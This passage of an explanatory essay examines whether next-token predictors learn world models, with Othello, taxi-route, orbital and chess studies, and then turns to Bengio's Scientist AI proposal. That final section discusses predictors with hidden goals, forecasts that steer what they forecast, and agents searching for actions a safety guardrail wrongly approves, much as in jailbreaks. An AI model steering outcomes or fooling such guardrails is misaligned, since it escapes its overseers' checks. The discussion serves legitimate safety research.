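The conditions are harder to meet. The hidden states must be equally common in the long run, and there must be at least as many tokens as states. No state's token probabilities can be a weighted combination of the other states' probabilities, which rules out the red and green machine, where both states have the same token probabilities. Real text has too few tokens, since a large vocabulary has perhaps 100,000, far fewer than the possible combinations of the hidden variables behind a text. The theorem also applies to a perfect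 predictor and guarantees nothing about one that is close to perfect.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from a model closer to language, in which hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. The concepts can influence one another in any way, and different concepts may produce the same text. They conclude that a language model's final vector is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. This would help explain why linear probes so often work.

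One condition, which is easy to satisfy, is that the vectors for different tokens point in enough different directions. Another is that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. The remaining conditions are that swapping one reference token for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, even when the context is known.

Together, these conditions mean that the context must nearly settle the concepts before any of the reference tokens appears. That is plausible for the language or topic of a long document, but it poorly describes the undecided reader on the last page of the detective novel, whose beliefs the next token could sharply change. The approximation is best justified when little uncertainty about the hidden variables remains. A linear map also can't recover the probabilities of all combinations of concepts if there are more combinations than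 numbers in the vector.

Models that predict latents have a similar problem. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that current training objectives for these models fail to recover the process that generated the data.

### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

The best-known experimental case for world models comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

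*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next move in an Othello game from the list of previous moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The researchers didn't give it the rules or show it a board. In one version, the training games were sequences of random legal moves, so predicting well meant spreading probability evenly over the legal moves, which depend on the whole board. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and concluded that the network uses it to produce moves.

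*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can recover the state of the Othello board if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and that the models had learned very similar features.

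This is good evidence for a world model in the weak sense. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested something closer to the middle sense. They considered worlds with a finite number of states, where fixed rules determine which tokens are legal in each state and which state each token leads to. A network has recovered such a world completely if it predicts exactly the legal tokens after every possible sequence, but it may be right almost always and still have recovered none of the world's structure.

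"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a model always gives every column a probability of 1/7. The model keeps no record of the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills, so its log loss is also close to the best possible.

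The team compares longer continuations to find such failures. Two sequences should allow the same continuations if and only if they lead to the same state. In one pair of smaller Connect-4 boards, no sequence of fewer than four moves distinguishes them, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and probes could apparently read the current location from their internal representations. But the models often failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. A map reconstructed from their predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers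 above other streets. The models also failed to find routes reliably when forced to take detours.

The tests count a turn as allowed if the network gives it more than a cutoff probability, so a little probability on an impossible turn can add a false street to the reconstructed map. The team also checked different cutoffs. The failure on detours doesn't depend on the map, and the training data would lead one to expect it. Shortest routes seldom contain detours, so the networks had little chance to learn what to do after one. Networks trained on random sequences recovered the rules better than those trained on purposeful ones, presumably because random sequences reach more of the unusual states.

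### Kepler without Newton

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

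Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and converted the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

A physicist who knows Newton's mechanics needs only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on masses, distances and velocities. So the team tested the network by training it further on small samples of such quantities and examining how it generalized to new cases. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

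They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Each of four other samples gave a different meaningless formula. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

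That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and the training data contained barely any information about mass. A heavier planet in the same place and moving at the same speed would follow nearly the same orbit. Its mass could show only in a slight wobble of the sun, and for a planet like Jupiter this wobble is smaller than one bin. But the lack of information about mass doesn't explain why only two of the five formulas contain the distance, or why the force doesn't fall with the square of the distance in either of them.

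The best reply is *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), which traces part of the failure to the tokens. Neighbouring bins begin training with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the published orbital network, the best linear map from bins to true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, which makes it hard to compute distances, let alone forces.

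They therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates with squared error, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from small mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the networks could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity.

| Positions available | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
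| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it. With only two positions, it can't fit the ellipse directly and instead computes something like the force. The simplified data contain one planet and a fixed sun, so the force depends only on the planet's position and is easier to compute than in the original study. But the result weakens the idea that the accurate orbital predictor must have been a collection of unrelated heuristics. A transformer can predict orbits using a compact, correct description of them, though not the one the researchers had in mind.

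The network with the long context also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. So in this case the better predictor had the less general model. If a passing star pushed the planet into a new orbit, the earlier positions would lie on the old ellipse, and a network that relied on them would predict the wrong path. Newton's method would need only two positions from after the push.

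Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample of labelled games, and checked whether different games that reach the same board received the same prediction. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one without pretraining scored 0.708, though other kinds of network did gain from pretraining on this measure. When the team trained a network to output the board, the boards it got wrong often still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves, so it had often recovered just enough of the board to predict the next move.

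This is compatible with the probes' success, since probes may be able to read the board from a network that doesn't use it to learn something new from a few examples.

### Forcing chess networks into illegal moves

A network can also seem reliable because nobody has tested it on the games where it fails. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each and searched for games in which they break the rules. On test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose a legal move 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a network with the upper rate would make an illegal move in only 1.4% of games with 70 replies.

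In each test, the network played black against an opponent that made only legal moves. The network always chose its most probable move. The strongest opponent looked one step ahead and chose the move that led the network to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The team started from 1,000 openings and measured the share of games in which the network eventually made an illegal move. The table covers networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

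| Training games | White plays the network's favourite legal moves | White plays at random | White seeks an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 42% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random games | 17% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 29% | 11% | about 39% |
| 16 million human games, tested after 60 random moves | 35% | 50% | 86% |

More data helped, but none of the 24 networks always followed the rules. The network trained on human games failed in most games against the strongest opponent when each side first made 30 random moves. Without those random moves, it looked the most reliable of the networks. Its predictions concentrate on sensible moves, which tend to keep the game in familiar positions.

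The team also trained some networks on the full set of legal moves at every point, to teach them the rules more directly. Many of these networks suddenly became unreliable once a game grew longer than any in the training data. The rules of chess don't change after 150 moves, so a network that applied them to a record of the board should not have this problem.

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted linear probes that read the board from the final layer. Choosing moves that confused the probe was not an effective way to make the networks predict illegal moves. When it did work on the networks trained on large collections, the probe's board usually still showed that the predicted move was illegal. The board could therefore be read from the final layer, but the network's output was inconsistent with it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the networks.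 That may be too strong, since an earlier layer could use a board record that the final layer retains but doesn't use, as in the experiments on belief states.

An adversarial test is also strict, because one illegal move in a long game counts as a failure even if the network keeps a good but imperfect record of the board. The results show that these networks have not learned the rules exactly, but they don't show how much of the rules the networks apply in ordinary games.

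### From small networks to large ones

The networks in the Manhattan, orbital and chess studies are all small by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. This narrow training should have made their task easier in one respect, since few subjects in a language model's training data have 20 billion tokens of flawless, consistent examples. If a network doesn't learn the law of gravity from data like that, it is fair to doubt that prediction alone would lead a larger network to unknown laws.

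But narrow data also removes a reason to build a general model. A model trained only on orbits just has to predict where the planet goes next, and it can do that by fitting an ellipse. Ordinary text includes worked calculations of gravitational force, accounts of spacecraft that changed course, and exam questions about what would happen if the sun were heavier. A language model has to predict the answers too, so its training directly rewards some of the abilities included in the strong sense of "world model". It also doesn't need to discover Newton's law, which appears many times in the text.

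Some evidence falls between these extremes, such as the work on Othello with Mistral and LLaMA-2. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes tests of language models trained further on plans, using linear probes and the probabilities the models give to valid and invalid actions. The paper doesn't take success for granted, because the models learn only from valid plans and then have to recognize invalid actions.

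The small studies show that very accurate prediction on the training distribution does not guarantee a world model in the middle or strong sense. They are much weaker evidence that a particular large language model lacks one, since its data, size and later training differ from those of the models studied.

### How much world modelling lowers the loss

A network with limited capacity will tend to learn whatever lowers its loss most per unit of capacity, and many facts about the world lower it very little. In the detective novel, knowing the culprit for certain would lower the undecided reader's loss on the last page by an average of 1.295 bits. If the novel has 100,000 tokens, that is 0.000013 bits per token. Following the clues may help predict other passages too, but much of the work of solving the case improves the prediction of only one word. Spelling, grammar and the characters' names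 affect the loss on almost every line.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues say they think sufficiently capable language models are well described as having a model of the world. What people write depends on their surroundings and on other people, so a network can't predict an author well by modelling the author alone. They also describe "diminishing returns on token prediction accuracy with more world simulation", and they expect such a network to represent the author's immediate surroundings in detail and more distant things coarsely.

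This is a reasonable expectation about a network that already predicts by modelling the world, but it leaves open how detailed the model will be. The orbital networks complicate the question, because the features most useful for prediction need not be the ones a scientist would call fundamental. Some facts may never be worth representing, and others become worth representing only in a larger network that has already learned the easier regularities. Still others, such as the factors of a product of two large primes, take more computation to work out than any affordable network has.

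Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't tell us whether it has a model of the world. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what it does inside. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Similarly, training on prediction may have produced a network whose internal steps are very different from looking up which token usually follows another.

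Research at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the usual line length. It represents these two counts as positions along twisted curves in a space of about six dimensions, and compares them by rotating one curve against the other. This mechanism would be hard to guess from the training objective.

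Alexander thinks the overall result probably looks like a world model. His argument is stronger as an objection to calling a network "just" a next-token predictor than as support for that conclusion. If the task doesn't show that a network relies on shallow statistics, it doesn't show that the network simulates the world either. Two of Liu and Sanborn's transformers both learned to predict a planet's next position, but one came to represent ellipses and the other forces.

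### A theorem about agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for systems that act, success requires a world model. The proof concerns an agent that receives goals and chooses actions in a world with finitely many states. The agent can see which state the world is in, and every state is reachable from every other. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A world model here means a good estimate of those probabilities, which is close to the strong sense of the term because it covers the results of actions.

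The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button rings a bell 30% of the time. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and offer two ways to succeed. It can first raise its left hand and then get at most *k* rings, or first raise its right hand and then get more than *k*. A capable agent picks the more likely outcome, so it raises its right hand for every *k* up to 29 and its left hand from 30 upwards. We can infer from the switch at 30 that the bell's probability is about 30%, without looking inside the agent or listening to the bell.

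Real agents make mistakes. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate, so that on every goal it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Let *n* be the greatest number of successive steps in its goals. For an action that leads to a certain state with probability *P*, the error in the extracted estimate is then at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.3 and *n* = 101, this is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. With goals of 10,001 steps, the perfect agent's figure falls to 0.0065. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

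Richens and colleagues also prove that long goals are essential. If an agent is perfect at goals that depend only on the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between two options achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about them, so meeting a weaker requirement wouldn't show that an agent has a world model.

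The extension to hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the best agent makes an informed choice at the first step, such as which hand to raise, and then wanders at random until it has met the conditions. It may never find out whether it succeeded, but its first choice must still reflect how the true states behave, because the goals refer to those states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind the observations.

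A base model's training objective refers only to tokens, so the model has to get right only those aspects of the hidden states that affect the text. For example, an agent trying to open the red and green machine safely would need to know how its colours change, even though this isn't needed to predict the machine's symbols.

The theorem also requires competence at many different goals, which a predictor lacks. It assumes a limit on failure at each goal used to extract the probabilities, or at least good average performance on them, and those goals can be quite unlike anything in the agent's training data. Log loss is an average over the training text, so a predictor can score well overall and still predict very poorly in rare contexts, as the mixtures of sources showed.

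A predictor outputs probabilities directly, so in one way it reveals more than an agent does. If a text recorded every state, action and result, a perfect predictor's output would include the probability of each result given the action, and no theorem would be needed to recover it. But those probabilities reflect the circumstances in which people happened to act. In diaries, carrying an umbrella often precedes rain, because people look at the sky before they leave. A perfect predictor of diaries should therefore assign rain a higher probability after an umbrella is mentioned, even though carrying one wouldn't help an agent whose goal is a wet garden. The theorem avoids this confusion by assuming that the current state is known and that the agent chooses the action.

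Post-training that teaches a language model to carry out long tasks can bring it closer to the theorem's assumptions. If the model then succeeds reliably at a wide enough range of goals in a computer terminal, its behaviour must contain a good model of what commands do there. This follows from its success as an agent, regardless of how well it predicts text.

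## Does the distribution describe the text or the world?

A perfect predictor of text gives the probability that somebody will write certain words, which may differ from the probability that the words are true. After "My horoscope says that this week I will", it should assign a high probability to good news, however the writer's week turns out. The two probabilities match only where writers report events about as often as those events happen.

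### The right probability for "heads"

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) explains the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model has to complete "The coin landed on". The right probability for "heads" depends on what the model is for.

- If it should continue the text as people would, it should match how often people write "heads" there. That might be 75%, because writers may favour the word.
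- If it should make one guess and be right as often as possible, it should give "heads" 100%.
- If it should tell a user the chance of heads, the answer is 60%.

Log loss rewards a model for matching what people write, and what they write depends on their situation. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If the writers all saw it land and reported the result faithfully, they would write "heads" 60% of the time, which matches the coin's chance of heads. If they were guessing before the toss and wanted to be right, they would all write "heads", and a model trained with log loss on those guesses should assign "heads" a probability of 1. For the guesses to reproduce the 60%, the writers would have to know the true chance and pick their guesses at random in that proportion, which would make them right less often than always guessing "heads".

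Small changes to a prompt can change the task. After the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability equal to how often it follows that fragment in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, the model should answer "are" every time. Hu and Levy (2023) expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend reply that a difference between them is not a defect.

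### Green bananas

Writers also leave out what everybody knows. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding by Paik and colleagues that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones they write about and 60% of the green ones. Then 1.9% of references to bananas call them yellow (0.95 × 0.02) and 3% call them green (0.05 × 0.60). Green therefore accounts for 61% of the colours mentioned, and a perfect predictor should assign it a probability of 61%, given that the text names a colour.

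A world in which 61% of bananas are green and writers mention both colours equally often would give the colour word exactly the same probabilities. To see why, let *s* be a state of the world and *x* a text. Then

P(*x*) = Σ P(*s*) P(*x* | *s*),

where P(*s*) describes the world and P(*x* | *s*) describes what people write about it. Text shows only the sum. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) puts this by calling text a partial observation, since several states of the world can lie behind similar wording.

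We therefore need to distinguish three distributions. The full process covers the world and its writers together, the text distribution is what remains when we keep only the words, and the model's distribution approximates the text distribution. More data and bigger networks bring the model closer to the text distribution, but they don't change the difference between how often people call bananas green and how often bananas are green. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says of such a model that "no term in its objective refers to the world".

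The network may still have information about the world. Other texts distinguish the two banana worlds, since encyclopaedias say that ripe bananas are yellow and novelists compare yellow things to bananas. Representing both the usual colour and people's habit of not mentioning it would help a network predict all this text. Small transformers trained only on letters came to track hidden states in much the same way. The 95% would then be somewhere inside the network, or in its answer to a different question, rather than in the probability of the next word.

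### When token probabilities work as confidence anyway

Wagner and Abend conclude that nobody should read token probabilities as the probabilities of events. They say people who measure overconfidence in post-trained models are making a "category error." A model asked for an economist's birthday should give the most likely date whether or not it is confident, and its answer should mention any uncertainty.

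The warning is right about what a reward for correctness favours, but it is too strong as a general rule. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' answers to factual questions were well calibrated, probably because text that has already answered several trivia questions correctly usually gets the next one right too. When writers are reliable, how often a statement appears in text is close to its probability of being true. The warning applies in full where misconceptions are common, because false statements are then frequent too.

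The difference between describing text and describing the world also matters for opinions. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% thought the Earth was round, 10% thought it was flat and 10% were unsure. A model that samples its answers in these proportions will tell about a tenth of the users who ask that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer a single answer that describes the split and the evidence. The share of people who give an answer is also different from the probability that it is true, even when the majority is right. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though only about 60% of people give the right answer.

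### Asking for the number

Their remedy, which they call second-order prediction, is to have the model state the probability in its answer, either as a number or in words such as "probably heads". The conflict between accuracy and honesty then disappears, because "60%" is the accurate answer to how likely heads is.

A stated probability is still text, so a base model that completes "The chance of rain tomorrow is" should predict the number a writer would put there, including the writer's errors and preference for round numbers. Wagner and Abend accept that a model needs extensive post-training to state good probabilities, but they see no fundamental obstacle to it. That training has to use a proper scoring rule, because we can observe only whether an event happened, not its probability.

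The evidence they cite is mixed. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, but Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated probabilities were often poorly calibrated too. Two other results support the proposal more clearly. GPT-4o successfully described distributions it couldn't sample from, and models trained with a Brier score stated well-calibrated confidence.

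Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how people answer survey questions (*What a Calibrated Probability Hides*). They measured the distance between its predictions and the real answers by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that is zero when two distributions are equal. On American opinion polls, the divergence was 0.060 before training. Rewarding the log score of a stated distribution lowered it to 0.036, while rewarding exact matches with single respondents raised it to 0.182. However, the survey distributions are frequencies of human choices, and a model that learns to state them hasn't necessarily learned to state the chance of rain or of a drug working.

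Long answers remain a problem because nobody can list every possible short story with its probability. Wagner and Abend suggest that a model could first reason its way to a distribution over something simpler, such as the topic, and then write a story to match.

### Half the viewers sad, or every viewer torn

Even a perfectly calibrated stated probability can leave out why the outcome is uncertain. In Li and colleagues' main example, a model predicts a 50% chance that a viewer of Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* will report contentment and a 50% chance that they will report sadness. Perhaps half of the viewers see a peaceful night and are content, while the other half think of a distant home and are sad. Or perhaps every viewer is torn between the two feelings. The forecast is calibrated in both cases. Finding out which kind of viewer is looking would help in the first case, but in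 the second, viewers don't differ in this way, and only more evidence could settle the matter.

The cost of pooling the viewers is the mutual information between a person's answer *Y* and their belief *B*, here their way of seeing the painting:

I(*Y*; *B*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *B*).

H(*Y*) is the entropy of the answer, and H(*Y* | *B*) is the average entropy left once we know the belief. Their difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit per answer with two settled camps and 1 − 1 = 0 bits with torn viewers.

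Demographic labels remove only part of the loss. Suppose the viewers fall into two fixed camps of equal size, and their language matches their camp 70% of the time. Knowing a viewer's language then reduces the loss by 1 − H(0.7) = 0.12 bits, and the other 0.88 bits come from differences among viewers who share a language.

Li and colleagues propose Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO) as a remedy. The model writes a short list of beliefs, estimates how common each one is and who tends to hold it, and predicts how its holders would answer. Training then uses Bayes' rule to divide the credit for each real answer among the beliefs. Suppose the model lists two equally common beliefs and gives "sad" a probability of 80% under the first and 10% under the second. If we ignore language, a viewer who answers "sad" holds the first belief with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 8/9, so that belief's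 predictions get eight-ninths of the weight when this answer is scored. When the model is used, it receives only the question.

The table compares BGPO with the best of the other methods for the 4-billion-parameter model. The divergence is averaged over groups of respondents, such as party supporters or speakers of one language. The last column shows how much of the group labels' information BGPO's predictions used.

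| Questions | Best other method | BGPO | Label information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion polls | 0.043 | 0.024 | 56% |
| Opinion polls across countries | 0.058 | 0.045 | 13% |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.056 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Emotions on seeing a painting | 0.316 | 0.302 | 7% |
| Beauty of photographs | 0.220 | 0.203 | 3% |

BGPO had the lowest divergence on all five tasks, though the gain was small on the two picture tasks. Each painting had only a few answers per language, so those targets are noisy. BGPO also generated up to about 13,600 tokens per question at each training step, compared with 4,100 for the baselines.

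Better group predictions don't prove that the listed beliefs are real. For one painting of a ruined city, BGPO predicted that 41% of the Arabic-language respondents would choose awe, when 80% did. It also estimated that 37% of viewers held a belief that favours sadness, though no respondent chose sadness. A separate test of the beliefs used artificial raters, who each chose an object from a scene by one of four rules, such as picking the large object or the leftmost one. BGPO sorted the raters almost perfectly. For the rarest rule, which a tenth of them followed, its divergence was 0.018, compared with 0.361 for training on each label group separately.

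The artificial raters carried labels that matched their rules 70% of the time. BGPO needs such labels because it receives only one answer per person. If the labels were unrelated to how people see the painting, two groups with settled views would produce the same data as a crowd of torn viewers, and BGPO's small penalty for each listed belief would favour the simpler explanation that everyone is torn. As with the bananas, a better training method can't recover a distinction that isn't in the data. Asking the same viewers twice on different days might reveal it.

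### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, wants training data to distinguish what people say from what is true. The core of his design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

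The raw text would be much the same as for a language model, but software would first rewrite it as true statements. Measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of programs go in as plain facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something on a particular date. A web page that calls the Earth flat becomes the true statement that this page called the Earth flat. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate.

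The training target is the Bayesian posterior over such statements, P(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *y* is a statement, *x* is a context and *D* is a fixed dataset. The prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions. The posterior averages over hypotheses, much like the earlier average over possible sources, but these hypotheses describe the world as well as the writer.

Suppose a rumour has a 10% prior probability of being true, and a gossip site would print it 50% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Once the site prints it, it is certain that the site made the claim, but the probability that the rumour is true rises only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.36) = 12%. If the rumour appears instead in a careful newspaper, which would also print it 50% of the time if it were true but only 0.5% of the time if it were false, the probability rises to 92%. In either case, a text predictor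 has to represent the fact that the outlet printed the rumour, while the Scientist AI predictor also has to estimate the probability that the rumour is true.

For every communication act, a second model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for what somebody wrote, and "what they wrote is true" must always be among them. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over several sets of them. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio says that however many people assert that the Earth is flat, the predictor should favour the explanation that they belong to a group with a false belief, because this also fits everything else known about the planet.

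In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) claim that this change of target loses nothing, because one can still ask for the probability that a given token comes next in a given document. A perfect Scientist AI predictor would therefore contain a perfect text predictor.

The weak point is that a hidden variable labelled "X is true" might in practice come to mean "a well-informed person would say X", which predicts much of the same text. For most topics, such as people's motives, the data contain only what people said or wrote, so no example shows the predictor the right answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that real facts explain the data more simply, because one fact about a chemical accounts for what thousands of people write about it in many languages, and it has to agree with the measurements. They list this as an assumption to test.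 In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, and Bengio named this possible drift in meaning. He has arguments that it won't happen but can't completely rule it out.

### The safety argument

Bengio wants such a predictor for safety. He thinks language models pick up unintended goals when they are trained to imitate people and then to earn their approval. He expects that a predictor that only explains data would have no such goals. But accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, because forecasts can influence what they forecast. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then deliberately plays to lose.

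Bengio and colleagues describe a number that starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. People react to the published probability that it will go up, and their reaction makes any forecast between 25% and 75% correct. Forecasting 75% whenever the number is below ten and 25% whenever it is above ten would therefore be perfectly calibrated, but it would also steer the number toward ten.

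Their main safeguard is a training rule they call consequence-invariance. Training may score a predictor on how well it explains a fixed dataset, but may never favour one because of what happens after people receive its answers. Formally, if two futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them must make no difference to training. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to ten, since it would have to pull equally towards minus ten. They acknowledge that it could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

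The second safeguard is a guardrail that checks each answer before it is released. Separate code queries the predictor for the probability of a defined harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% probability that they would, but it also assigns a 30% probability that saying so would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

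A guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates harm, and the main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a predictor that does so dangerously. Group all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band when the network's parameters are still random, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every stage of training

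P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof is short. The share is at most *CR* in each band, so it is at most *CR* on average over the bands. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 1,000, the risk is at most 0.1%. If *C* is 100,000, it is at most 10%. The bound depends on *C* and *R*, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly.

They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the guardrail to miss all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but this estimate does. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so one mistaken generalization, such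 as that slow harm doesn't count, could produce all 10,000 errors. The share might then be closer to 1% than to 10 to the power of −20,000.

The argument about *C* is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, but one would need to measure such accidents. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where trained networks end up. Bengio and colleagues note that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but couldn't certify it.

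The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, which depends on whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. It further assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the data to cause harm. It covers only hidden goals in the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor as outside its scope.

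### Objections and tests

Excluding agents matters a great deal because a good predictor is easy to turn into one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised this as a criticism of the plan, since someone could repeatedly ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action. Bengio agrees and now intends to build agents this way. He worries that a clever agent could search for actions the guardrail wrongly approves, as people do when they jailbreak a chatbot. He proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are, and reject a question when the answer is unreliable. This proposal depends on whether those second estimates stay accurate under the same kind of search.

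Another objection, about honesty, is that a network might have information that its answers leave out, a problem AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say they solve it only in part. They guarantee that, in the limit of enough data and computation, the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not, but it may still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out more. That may be enough for a guardrail that blocks whatever it is unsure about, though it would also block many harmless things.

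Listeners at Bengio's talk asked about poisoned data. He replied that a planted claim enters the data only as a record that some website made it, so an instruction hidden in a web page is just something somebody wrote. This seems an advantage over current models, though it fails if an attacker can fool the labelling software. Listeners also asked whose values define harm, and he said that society should decide, preferably by democratic means.

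*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments, and it specifies what the labelling software must achieve without giving an algorithm. It proposes several tests. One would ask both whether something is true and whether somebody would say it, then check that the answers differ where they should and stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. Another would search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. A smaller first step would be to train an existing language model further on relabelled data and see whether it reasons more accurately or behaves more safely.

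There is some indirect evidence on the Explainer, whose method resembles the sampling of possible sources that helped Gagnon and colleagues' smallest transformer but not their largest. In July 2026, LawZero announced that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026).
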